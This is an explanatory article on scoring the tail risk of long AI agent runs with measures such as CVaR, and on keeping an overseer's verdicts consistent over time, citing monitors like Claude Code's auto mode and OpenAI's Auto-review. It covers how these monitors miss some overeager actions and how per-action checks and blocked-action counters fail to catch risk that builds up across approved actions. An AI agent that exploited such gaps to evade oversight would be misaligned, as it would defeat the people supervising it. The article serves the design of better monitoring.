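# Scoring the tail risk of long runs of AI agent actions consistently over time

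## What a risk score for a long run of agent actions has to do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to another system. It reads the result of each action and then chooses its next step. A run is the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations on one task. Researchers often call it a trajectory.

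Agent runs can now last more than a day. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a team of 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). A single agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ran for about 25 hours without interruption when told to build a design tool from an empty repository (Choi, 2026, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*). The software surrounding the model may call it thousands of times over a run of hours or days, according to the essay *Long-running Agents*.

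A person cannot approve every command in such a run, so a runtime overseer checks the agent's actions as it runs. The overseer, which can be software or a person, can allow an action, block it or escalate it, that is, pass the decision to someone else. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. A similar classifier is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro told her that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m.

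OpenAI has a comparable overseer called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its workload inside the company. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent may act without asking. A separate agent reviewed the 720 that reached beyond it, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the coding agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

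Auto-review is meant to stop harm that is serious or hard to reverse, such as leaked data, exposed secrets, deleted files or weakened security settings. An overseer needs a common scale to compare such different harms. The loss of a run is a number that measures the harm done by the time the run ends, such as money lost or hours of downtime, and a higher number is worse. Choosing the scale is a separate, hard problem that must be solved before the mathematics of risk can be applied.

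Most runs end with no loss or a small one. Tail risk is the risk of rare, severe outcomes, and the average loss is a poor guide to it. A run that is certain to require one hour of repair work has the same average loss as a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of requiring 10,000 hours, but few people in charge of a production database would call them equally risky.

### Why a check on each action does not settle the matter

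Suppose each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. Most reviewers would let such an action through. If the actions are independent, meaning that harm from one doesn't change the chance of harm from another, the chance of at least one serious harm over n actions is 1 − 0.9999^n. That is about 1% over 100 actions, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000.

The reviewer has made no mistake at any single step, but the limit applies only to individual actions, and the risk of harm adds up over the run. A stricter limit would help in principle. Keeping the chance of harm over 10,000 actions to 1% would require a limit of about one in a million per action. It is doubtful that any reviewer, human or software, can tell a one-in-a-million command from a one-in-ten-thousand command by reading it.

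Real actions are not independent, which makes the per-action figure even less informative. If all the danger in a run comes from one misunderstanding of the user's request, which is either there from the beginning or not, the 10,000 chances of harm coincide, and the risk of the whole run may be no more than 1 in 10,000. If each danger instead occurs only in runs where the others do not, the risks add up to 100%. The same per-action figure is therefore compatible with a run risk anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

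Overseers also miss some harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent transfers data unintentionally, weakens security or does something irreversible. It denied 90.3% of them. If a run contained ten such actions, and the overseer caught each independently at that rate, the chance that it would miss at least one would be 64%. A longer run can also help the overseer, because a harmful plan that needs several suspicious actions offers several chances to catch it. In a different test, which counted a success if Auto-review rejected any action in the run, it succeeded in 96.1% of cases. Having several chances is of little use against harm that a single command can do.

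The overseers in use count blocked actions over a run, but they don't add up the risk of the actions they approve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, Claude Code returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Auto-review similarly stops a run after repeated denials. These rules catch an agent that keeps attempting actions that get blocked, but an agent that takes 10,000 slightly risky actions, all of them approved, never triggers them.

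People who work with agents already take rough account of severity. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, because he weighs the time saved against the possible mistakes and "how catastrophic that would be". Like his rule, a risk score depends on both how bad a loss would be and how likely it is. It combines the possible final losses of a run with their probabilities into one number that an overseer can compare with a limit.

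### Measuring the tail

Risk scores of this kind come mostly from mathematical finance, where the run is an investment and the loss is money. A risk measure is a function that assigns a number to an uncertain loss. The two best known both start from a tail fraction, the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, that the score concerns. A tail fraction of 10% means the worst tenth of all the ways a run could end.

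Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss whose probability of being exceeded is at most the tail fraction. If an action does harm of size 2 with probability 5% and no harm otherwise, its VaR at a tail fraction of 10% is 0, because the chance of a loss above 0 is only 5%. If the harm were 200, the VaR would still be 0, because VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are.

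Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall or average value at risk, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the same example, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of the 5% with a loss of 2 and another 5% with a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 1. If the loss were 200 instead of 2, the CVaR would be 100.

Uğurlu (2018), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, defines CVaR exactly by averaging VaR over the tail. If a is the tail fraction and VaR(u) is the value at risk for tail fraction u, then

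CVaR = (1/a) × the integral of VaR(u) from u = 0 to u = a.

In the example, VaR(u) is 2 as long as u is below 5% and 0 from there on. The integral up to 10% is therefore 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1. (Uğurlu's own parameter α is one minus the tail fraction, here 0.9. Other papers use the same letter for the tail fraction itself, so it is worth checking before comparing their figures.)

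CVaR has an equivalent form that is often easier to compute with. The excess over a threshold s is the amount by which the loss exceeds s, or zero if it does not. CVaR is the smallest value, over all s, obtained by dividing the average excess by the tail fraction and then adding s. Setting s equal to the VaR attains this minimum. In the example, s is 0 and the average excess is 0.1, which again gives 1.

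A common shortcut for calculating CVaR goes wrong for agents. *DP for dynamic risk measures*, a textbook chapter on sequential decisions, at first defines CVaR as the average of all losses at least as large as the VaR. This works when losses spread smoothly over a range, but agent losses tend to be lumpy, with a large probability of being exactly zero. In the example, the VaR is 0 and every outcome is at least 0, so the shortcut returns the plain average, 0.1, instead of the true CVaR, 1. An exercise in the same chapter gives the formula for lumpy losses, which counts only as much of the probability at the VaR as is needed to fill the tail.

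CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, a class that Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999. Coherent measures satisfy four axioms. Monotonicity means that if one plan loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its score is at least as high. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed loss raises the score by the amount of that loss. Positive homogeneity means that the score scales with the loss, so doubling every loss doubles the score, and it makes no difference whether the overseer counts in minutes or hours. Subadditivity means that the score of two losses together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.

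Subadditivity is the axiom most relevant to an overseer that checks actions one by one, and VaR violates it. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 independent actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. If each harm counts as a loss of 1, the VaR of each action at a tail fraction of 10% is 0, and so is their sum. An overseer that used VaR on each action would therefore find no risk. But the VaR of the whole run at the same tail fraction is 2, because the chance of more than one harm is about 26% and the chance of more than two is about 8%.

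Adding up the CVaRs of single actions gives a ceiling on the CVaR of the run, though the ceiling can be far too high. Here each action has a CVaR of 0.001 and these add up to 10, while the CVaR of the run is about 3. The ceiling is useful to an overseer that deducts each action's score from a fixed allowance.

Not everyone accepts all four axioms. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, find a consensus on monotonicity and translation invariance. Critics of the other two point out that a loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad if it exhausts the reserves of whoever bears it. Convex risk measures address this objection by replacing both disputed axioms with a weaker one: the score of a weighted average of two losses is no higher than the same weighted average of their scores. Every coherent measure is convex, but some useful convex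 measures, such as the exponential score, are not coherent.

### Scores before and during the run

All these definitions concern an uncertain loss viewed from one moment. An overseer assesses the same run at many moments and learns something after every action. There are three ways to extend a risk measure to this setting.

A static score applies the measure once, at the start of the run, to the run's total loss. A conditional score applies the same measure again midway, using probabilities updated for what has happened so far. For instance, if a backup has just failed, the conditional score covers only the outcomes still possible without a backup.

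A recursive, or nested, score works backwards from the end of the run. It scores the last step by applying a one-step risk measure to the final loss. It then scores the step before by applying the measure to that score as if it were the loss, and so on back to the start. The score at the start therefore has as many nested layers of risk as the run has steps.

Static scores such as VaR and CVaR are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probability distribution of the final losses. Two plans with the same loss distribution get the same static score, even if the outcome of one becomes known gradually and the outcome of the other all at once. A recursive score can differ between the two, so splitting a plan into smaller steps can change its recursive score.

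Time consistency is the requirement that scores made at different moments do not contradict one another. In words: if one plan scores at least as high as another in every situation that can arise later, it must also score at least as high now. Write ρₜ(L) for the score at time t of a plan with final loss L. Uğurlu's formal definition is that, for any two plans with losses L and M and for every time t before the end,

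if ρₜ₊₁(L) ≥ ρₜ₊₁(M) in every situation possible at time t + 1, then ρₜ(L) ≥ ρₜ(M).

Coache and Jaimungal use a version for plans that incur costs along the way. If two plans have identical costs between an earlier and a later time, and the first is no riskier than the second from the later time on, then the first must also be no riskier from the earlier time on.

Time consistency allows a plan's score to change as the overseer learns more. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a situation where a loss of 5 is certain, and otherwise does no harm. Its CVaR at the start, again at a tail fraction of 10%, is 0.5. In the bad situation, its conditional score is 5. With a limit of 1, the plan passes at the start but fails in the bad situation. This is acceptable because the overseer has learned something bad. Time consistency only rules out ranking two plans one way now when the overseer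 already knows it will rank them the other way whatever it learns.

*DP for dynamic risk measures* uses a stronger definition, calling a risk measure time-consistent when the static and recursive scores are equal. A recursive score built from CVaR satisfies Uğurlu's definition, because each step applies a monotone measure, which preserves the order of the scores fed into it. But it generally differs from the static CVaR of the same run. The weaker definition, which requires that the order of plans not flip, is the one that matters for an overseer's choices.

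### Two plans that change places

CVaR recalculated at each moment fails the test, as an example with a coin flip shows. The tail fraction stays at 10%. Plan X begins with a fair coin flip. In branch 1, the loss is certain to be 1. In branch 2, the loss is 2 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Plan Y has a certain loss of 1.1, whichever way the coin lands.

Suppose an agent has to move a database, and the loss is measured in hours of downtime. Under plan X, the agent first runs a compatibility test that has a 50% chance of passing. If the test fails, the agent takes a slow route with exactly one hour of downtime. If it passes, the agent takes a fast route that normally causes no downtime but goes wrong one time in twenty, causing two hours of downtime. Plan Y is a standard procedure that always takes the database offline for 66 minutes.

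After the coin flip, plan X has a CVaR of 1 in both branches. In branch 1, every outcome is a loss of 1. In branch 2, as in the earlier example, half of the worst 10% of outcomes have a loss of 2 and the other half have a loss of 0, so the average is 1. Plan Y scores 1.1 in both branches, since the CVaR of a certain loss is that loss.

At the start, plan X has three possible outcomes. The loss is 2 with probability 2.5%, which is half of 5%. It is 1 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 47.5%. The worst 10% consists of the whole 2.5% with a loss of 2, and then another 7.5% with a loss of 1. The CVaR is

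(0.025 × 2 + 0.075 × 1) / 0.10 = 0.125 / 0.10 = 1.25.

| When the overseer computes CVaR | Plan X | Plan Y | Riskier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.25 | 1.1 | X |
| After the coin flip, in branch 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Y |
| After the coin flip, in branch 2 | 1 | 1.1 | Y |

Plan X scores as riskier at the start, so an overseer that picks the plan with the lower score picks Y. Whichever way the coin lands, Y then scores as riskier, and the same overseer, using the same measure and tail fraction, would rather have had X. The overseer could have predicted this regret before the flip.

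The reversal happens because the conditional and static scores take the tail from different sets of runs. Each conditional score, computed after the flip, covers the worst 10% of one branch, which is 5% of all runs because each branch contains half of them. In branch 2, only half of that 5% are bad outcomes, and the rest are harmless. The static score covers the worst 10% of all runs, regardless of branch. It includes the bad runs from branch 2, which are 2.5% of all runs, and takes the other 7.5% from branch 1, where every run has a loss of 1. All three figures for plan X are correct for the runs they cover.

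This becomes a practical problem when the overseer enforces a limit, such as a maximum score of 1. The overseer then blocks Plan X if it reviews the whole plan before the compatibility test, but allows it if it checks only when the agent is about to touch the database, whichever branch the agent is in. Whether the agent may carry out the plan therefore depends on when the overseer checks. Late checks are common in practice. Auto-review, for example, evaluates an action when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. The same problem arises with any limit from 1 up to, but not including, 1.25, and, by positive homogeneity, when the losses and the limit are both a thousand times as large.

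A recursive score removes the contradiction. Working backwards, it gives plan X a score of 1 in each branch, so applying CVaR to those scores at the start also gives 1. Plan Y scores 1.1 at every point. However, plan X's score no longer describes the worst tenth of all runs, whose average loss is still 1.25. An overseer responsible for the worst tenth of final losses would be approving a plan that breaks its limit.

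Five approaches deal with this conflict. An overseer can score the whole run once, from its start; score it recursively from the end; use an exponential score, which averages the exponential of the loss and then takes a logarithm; deduct each action's risk from a fixed budget; or rely on a model that has learned to use the actions so far to forecast harm. The approaches differ in how splitting a plan into small steps affects the score, what they give up for consistency over time, and whether anyone can estimate rare losses while the agent is still running.

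## Scoring the whole run once, from its start

The simplest of the five approaches is to compute the static CVaR of a run's total loss. The people affected care about that total loss. If a database is down for three hours, its users hardly care whether one bad command or thirty small ones caused the outage, or at which step an overseer could have predicted it.

A static score is also easy to interpret. A database owner can understand "The worst 1% of runs caused two hours of downtime on average", dispute it, and turn it into a limit. The owner can also check it afterwards by sorting 1,000 finished runs by loss and averaging the worst ten. Checking a recursive score requires more than the final losses, because the score also depends on the probabilities at every step.

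In *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024) report similar arguments from earlier researchers, who found static scores easier to specify and interpret, and closer to a decision maker's sense of whether a final outcome is acceptable. These researchers criticised recursive scores as hard to justify and sometimes far too cautious. A static score still requires a choice of risk measure, and Haskell and colleagues see no established way to decide between CVaR, quantiles such as VaR, and expected utility.

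Bank regulators have adopted CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (current version January 2023) requires banks that calculate market-risk capital with their own models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, a tail fraction of 2.5%. They must do this for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses the models. The calculation starts from ten-day losses and scales them up to horizons as long as 120 days for risks that take longer to unwind. It must also reflect a year of severe stress, which the bank picks from a period going back at least to 2007.

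Some details of these rules would also suit agents. The rules give a bank only half the benefit of diversification, because the requirement for risks that the bank can model is the average of the whole portfolio's score and the sum of the scores of its risk classes. Where there is too little data for a model, the bank must use a stress scenario, and if the supervisor accepts none, it must assume the maximum possible loss. An overseer could do the same for a command it has never seen before.

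The Basel rules are a better precedent for using expected shortfall than for scoring only once. A bank recalculates its expected shortfall every day for a new ten-day window, which produces a series of conditional scores. An overseer that did the same within a single run would see its ranking of plans X and Y reverse.

### Tracking the running loss

An overseer that scores a run at its start still has to decide about every later action. It needs a rule that carries the first score forward without recalculating CVaR midway. One such rule rests on the threshold form of CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). With L for the loss of the run, q for the tail fraction, z for the threshold and E[(L − z)⁺] for the average excess over it,

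CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[(L − z)⁺] / q.

This works because the two terms move in opposite directions as z rises. A small increase in z raises the first term by the same amount. It lowers the second term by that amount times P(L > z)/q, because only runs with a loss above z have an excess to reduce. Raising z therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction q of runs have losses above z, and the sum stops falling when z reaches the VaR.

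Plan X, the database move that begins with a compatibility test, has a loss above 0 in 52.5% of runs and above 1 in 2.5%. At a tail fraction of 10%, the best threshold is therefore 1. The average excess over 1 is 0.025, so the score is 1 + 0.025/0.1 = 1.25, the same as before.

Once z is fixed, only the expected excess remains to be minimised. It is an ordinary average, and averages do not cause reversals, because the average at the start is always the average of the branch averages. For plan X with a threshold of 1, the expected excess is 0 in branch 1 and 0.05 in branch 2, so at the start it is 0.025.

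The overseer has to choose the plan and the threshold together. With the best threshold for each, plan X scores 1.25 and plan Y, with its certain loss of 1.1, scores 1.1. The overseer picks plan Y and a threshold of 1.1, and from then on it compares expected excesses over 1.1:

| Expected excess over 1.1 | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0225 | 0 |
| After the coin flip, in branch 1 | 0 | 0 |
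| After the coin flip, in branch 2 | 0.045 | 0 |

Plan Y is at least as good as plan X in every row, so the overseer has no reason to regret its choice. This requires precommitment, meaning that the overseer has to keep the threshold it fixed at the start. If it re-optimized the threshold after the coin flip, it would be computing the conditional CVaR, and plan X would look better in both branches.

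*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) extended the idea to runs of many steps. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the chosen action. Bäuerle and Ott reduced minimising CVaR to an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra variable. In Uğurlu's account of the result, all that matters from the past is the agent's current situation and the remaining threshold, which is z minus the losses so far.

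The planner works backwards from the end of the run, where the excess is the amount by which the losses exceed the threshold. One step earlier, it picks the action with the lowest expected excess for each situation and each remaining threshold, and it continues this way back to the start. It then repeats the procedure for other starting thresholds z and keeps the one with the lowest total score.

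An overseer that only has to protect an approved plan can use a single fixed threshold, z. Since CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds, a badly chosen z can give a figure above the true CVaR but not below it, provided the probabilities are right. Uğurlu suggests fixing z in advance at the VaR of some reference policy, which an overseer could estimate from the records of past runs. The overseer could then let the agent depart from the plan whenever the new course has no higher expected excess over z than the old one, and the CVaR of the run would stay at or below the approved figure.

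Oddly, this rule makes the overseer stop guarding against rare disasters in runs that have already gone badly. Suppose the threshold is 10 hours of downtime and the agent can choose between a certain loss of 1 hour and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 900 hours. If there has been no downtime so far, the certain hour adds nothing to the expected excess and the gamble adds 0.89 hours, so the overseer insists on the certain hour. If the run has already had 12 hours of downtime, every further hour counts in full. The certain hour then adds 1 hour and the gamble adds 0.9, so the overseer prefers the gamble. Uğurlu proves more generally that, when losses can't be negative, the problem becomes risk-neutral once a run has used up its threshold, meaning that only the average loss matters.

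Below the threshold, the rule can make the overseer indifferent to harm. If a failed compatibility test in plan X meant three certain hours of downtime instead of one, the worst tenth of runs would all be runs with a failed test, and the threshold would be 3. After a passed test, the overseer would then have no reason to prefer no downtime to two hours of it, because neither exceeds 3. Breaking ties by the lower average loss fixes this, but the example also shows a more basic objection to static scores, which is that how strict the overseer is in one branch depends on how bad things would have been in a branch that never happened.

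### Letting the tail fraction move

The overseer can also carry the start score forward by keeping CVaR but changing the tail fraction as it learns more. This method relies on a formula by Pflug and Pichler. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of the formula.

The worst 10% of all runs are spread over the branches, usually unevenly. Let pᵢ be the probability of branch i and wᵢ the share of the tail that comes from that branch. Of the runs in branch i, a fraction qwᵢ/pᵢ then belongs to the tail. In terms of losses, the formula is

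CVaR at q = the maximum over the shares w of the sum of wᵢ × (CVaR of branch i at tail fraction qwᵢ/pᵢ).

The shares must add up to 1, and no branch can supply more runs than it contains. Taking the maximum ensures that the tail consists of the worst runs.

In plan X, branch 1 supplies three quarters of the tail and branch 2 one quarter, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Each branch has a probability of one half, so the tail fraction is 0.1 × 0.75/0.5 = 15% in branch 1 and 0.1 × 0.25/0.5 = 5% in branch 2. The CVaR of branch 1 at 15% is 1, and the CVaR of branch 2 at 5% is 2. Together they give

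0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25.

Any other division of the tail gives a lower figure. With equal shares, for example, the tail fraction stays at 10% in both branches and the result is 1. The overseer got the same result when it recalculated CVaR after the coin flip. The reversal happened because the overseer kept the tail fraction at 10% when it should have changed it to 15% in one branch and 5% in the other.

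The overseer can repeat the calculation at every step, so it only needs to keep track of the current tail fraction. Unlike a running loss, which can take any value, the tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover its range with a fixed grid.

### Where the moving tail fraction goes wrong

The formula is exact for a plan whose actions are fixed in advance. In 2015, Chow and three colleagues used it to search for the best plan. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, picking the action with the best score for each combination of situation and tail fraction. They presented it as a way to find the plan with the best CVaR, provided the grid of tail fractions was fine enough. Several groups built on the algorithm, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

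Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search can fail no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has only one decision and a tail fraction of 50%. Outcomes are given here as losses, with 100 added to each so that none is negative. The agent is equally likely to be in situation A or situation B. In B it has no choice, and the loss is 90. In A it can take a safe action, with a certain loss of 100, or a risky one, with a 40% chance of losing 150 and a 60% chance of losing nothing.

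If the agent takes the safe action in A, the runs in A are the worst half of all runs, and the true CVaR is 100. If it takes the risky action, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs with a loss of 150 and another 30% with a loss of 90, so the true CVaR is (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. The safe action is therefore better, and the best possible score is 100.

The algorithm doesn't know in advance how much of the tail comes from A, so it tries every possible share:

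| Share of the tail from A | Risky action | Safe action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 60% | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 100% | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Under the formula, an action's true score is the highest figure in its column, which is 114 for the risky action and 100 for the safe one. The algorithm instead takes the lower figure in each row and then the highest of those, which is 96. No plan has that score. To reach it, the agent would have to take the safe action when less than 60% of the tail comes from A and the risky action when more does. But the share results from the agent's choice, so the agent can't observe it before choosing.

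The algorithm swaps a minimum over actions with a maximum over shares, and the order can change the answer. Tracking the running loss avoids this problem because the planner then minimises over both the actions and the threshold, and the order of two minimisations does not matter. Hau and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, a moving tail fraction does find the best plan for VaR. They also show that a similar formula for the entropic value at risk, a coherent relative of the exponential score, is wrong even for a fixed plan.

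A score of 96 instead of 100 understates the risk. With a limit of 98, an overseer relying on the algorithm would conclude that some plan is acceptable when none is. Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that when actions depend on the moving tail fraction, the reported CVaR of the losses can be too low but never too high.

They also explain where the error comes from, using a version of the example with a third action. Outcomes here are counted as losses, with 400 added to each. Situation B now has a loss of 200. In situation A, one action always loses 400, and another loses 500 or 0 with equal probability. The third action matters only if the tail fraction in A is above 50%. The overall tail fraction is again 50%.

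The algorithm divides the tail equally between A and B, so it uses a tail fraction of 50% in A. It therefore takes the certain loss of 400 there and reports a score of 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300. But with that choice, the worst half of all runs are exactly the runs in A, so the true score is 400. The correct tail fraction in A would have been 100%, but at 100% the algorithm's rule selects the third action, which would change the losses again. No tail fraction in A is consistent with both the rule and the losses that result from it. The algorithm also rejects the gamble between 500 and 0, whose true score is 350.

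The same example also rules out one of the method's attractions, a single rule that works for every tail fraction. When the starting tail fraction is 25%, 50% or 75%, a different one of the three actions in A is best each time. But the correct tail fraction on arrival in A is 50% in all three cases, so a rule based only on the situation and the current tail fraction would have to give three different actions at the same point. Godbout and Durand advise fixing the tail fraction first and designing the rule for it. They leave open whether anyone can tell that a rule has this error without calculating its static score directly.

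If the agent's behaviour in each situation is fixed and a runtime overseer only watches, the overseer can use the moving tail fraction to carry the original score over correctly to the present moment. But if it uses the current tail fraction to decide which actions to block or allow, it becomes part of a rule of the kind that Godbout and Durand study, and the scores it reports may be too low.

### Learning to minimise a static score

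All of these calculations assume known probabilities. In practice, a system has to learn from sample runs which actions lead to bad tails, and this is slow. With a fixed threshold, the learner gets its only signal at the end of the run, and the signal is zero unless the loss exceeds the threshold. At a tail fraction of 10%, the signal is zero in about nine runs out of ten.

*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) makes better use of each run by learning two forecasts for every step. These are the probability that the run will end in the tail and the expected remaining loss, with runs that end outside the tail counted as zero. The expected excess is the expected loss minus the probability times the remaining threshold. In branch 2 of plan X with a threshold of 1, for instance, the probability is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the expected excess is 0.1 − 0.05 × 1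 = 0.05.

Splitting the quantity in two lets the learner build up the second forecast step by step. Its value now is the average of its value at the next step plus the loss at this step times the next step's tail probability. The learner can therefore count a harmful action against the plan immediately, in proportion to the chance that the run will end badly, instead of waiting for the end.

Learners that minimise CVaR also tend to become too cautious, because they ignore successful runs and never learn what made them succeed. Researchers call this blindness to success. Kim and Min counter it by randomly varying the starting threshold during training, so that the learner sometimes takes risks and sometimes acts cautiously.

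They tested the method on two small simulated problems at a tail fraction of 10%. In the first, the agent can twice choose between a safe exit and a riskier path with a higher average payoff. The best plan takes the safe exit only when the payoffs so far have been poor, so the choice depends on the running total. In the worst tenth of runs, a learner that maximises the average payoff gets 1.96 on average. The new method gets 2.45, and the best possible figure is 2.50.

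The second problem is a grid with obstacles, where 30% of moves go in a wrong direction. The average loss in the worst tenth of runs was 58.37 for the learner that uses only averages and 55.84 for the new method, while the best possible was 53.34. The new method closed about half of the gap between the averages-only learner and the best possible result, compared with about nine tenths in the first problem. A standard learner using the running-loss method was less stable in both problems and ended up with a worse plan in the first.

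Even on the grid, Kim and Min's agent failed to find the best routes when they trained it from scratch, with or without random thresholds. It succeeded only after they first trained the forecasts on runs of an agent that maximises the average.

The theory behind the method also assumes that no single value of the remaining loss has a positive probability. This is true of the smoothly varying payoffs in these tests, but not of a typical agent run, where the most likely loss is exactly zero.

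## Scoring backwards, one step at a time

An overseer that uses a static score has to keep track of its threshold and the losses so far throughout the run. A recursive score avoids this because it depends only on the agent's current situation and what can still happen.

The best argument for a recursive score is that an overseer has to give a verdict at every step, and those verdicts should not contradict each other. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017) lists three ways a controller with an inconsistent risk measure can misbehave. It may deliberately seek losses, treat a situation as dangerous although every possible outcome is favourable, or accept a task as feasible within a risk limit when it is infeasible however events turn out. Plan X is a mild case of the second, because static CVaR blocks it before the compatibility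 test although it would pass after either result.

### The recursion and its proof

Write Rₜ for the recursive score at step t of a run with n steps, L for the final loss, and σ for a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR at a tail fraction of 10%. Then

Rₙ = L, and Rₜ = σ(Rₜ₊₁) for every earlier step t.

At each step, σ uses the probabilities as they stand at that moment. Consistency requires only that σ be monotone. Suppose plan A scores at least as high as plan B in every situation possible at step t + 1. Then

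Rₜ(A) = σ(Rₜ₊₁(A)) ≥ σ(Rₜ₊₁(B)) = Rₜ(B).

The middle inequality is the definition of monotonicity. Repeating the argument for each earlier step shows that the two plans keep the same order back to the start of the run.

Some popular scores lack monotonicity. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), Tamar, Chow and colleagues trained agents to choose among three investments. One agent, which penalised the standard deviation of its returns, chose an investment with an average return of 1. It passed over another that averaged 3 and never returned less than 1, because that investment's occasional enormous gains raised its standard deviation. An agent that penalised only returns below the average chose the better investment.

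Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, every consistent score has this recursive form. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) states the conditions for runs that incur losses along the way: a run without losses scores zero, higher losses never lower the score, and a known loss at the current step simply adds to the score.

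Let s be the score of a plan's remaining losses at step t + 1. A substitute plan has the same losses up to step t, then loses exactly s at step t + 1 and nothing afterwards. It also scores s at step t + 1, so the two plans tie there in every situation. A consistent score must then rank each at least as high as the other at step t, so they tie there too. The score at step t therefore depends on the future only through s, and the rule that turns s into the score at step t is the one-step measure.

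Jiang and Powell (2017) point out in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* that a designer can use this in reverse to get a consistent score just by choosing the one-step measures. These can differ between steps and situations. For example, an overseer could use a smaller tail fraction when the agent has permission to delete data, as long as the overseer's designer fixes that rule in advance. Jiang and Powell also suggest mixing CVaR with the plain average, so that the tail alone doesn't determine every choice.

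### A score for each situation

The one-step measure could in principle depend on everything that has happened in the run. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, see little practical value in this freedom, and it makes the search for a good plan intractable. Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures, which he introduced in the same work of 2010, remove it. The one-step measure may use only the current situation, the probabilities of the possible next situations, and their scores. The score of a situation is then

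V(now) = loss at this step + σ(V(next)),

and the best action is the one with the lowest value on the right-hand side. A planner can start at the end of the run and fill in one score per situation and step, which is ordinary dynamic programming with σ in place of the average.

Suppose an agent has two decisions left in a database move. It can first upgrade the storage software, which has a 2% chance of breaking the backup, or use a workaround that causes half an hour of downtime. It then moves the data by a fast or a slow route. The slow route always causes 2 hours of downtime. The fast route fails with probability 1%, and a failure costs 1 hour if the backup is intact and 100 hours if it is broken. At a tail fraction of 10%, the scores for the last decision are:

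| Situation | Fast route | Slow route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup intact | 0.1 | 2 | Fast |
| Backup broken | 10 | 2 | Slow |

An intact backup therefore scores 0.1 and a broken one scores 2. After an upgrade, the worst 10% of next situations is the 2% with a broken backup plus another 8% with an intact one, so the upgrade scores (0.02 × 2 + 0.08 × 0.1)/0.1 = 0.48. The workaround scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The planner chooses the upgrade, then the fast route if the backup survives and the slow route if it does not.

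The planner should choose the best action in every situation, not just a plan with the lowest score at the start. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that a plan can be optimal at the start under a recursive score and still be a bad choice later if the one-step measure is not strictly monotone. CVaR is not strictly monotone. If half of all runs are certain to lose 5 hours, a careful plan that loses nothing in the other half and a careless plan that loses 3 hours there both have a CVaR of 5 at the start, although an overseer of a run in that other half would prefer the careful plan.

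The "current situation" of a language-model agent is also less of a simplification than it sounds, because it has to include anything that affects later losses, such as the files the agent has read, the credentials it holds and perhaps the whole conversation. Hardly any two runs then pass through the same situation, so a table with a score for each situation is useless, and the overseer needs a model that generalises between similar situations.

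### An opponent who changes the odds

Every coherent risk measure can also be read as the average loss when an opponent may distort the probabilities within fixed limits. Singh and colleagues explain that, for CVaR, the opponent can raise the probability of any outcome to at most its true value divided by the tail fraction. A tail fraction of 10% therefore allows up to a tenfold increase. The opponent would raise the chance of a broken backup from 2% to 20%, which gives an average loss of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48, the same score as before.

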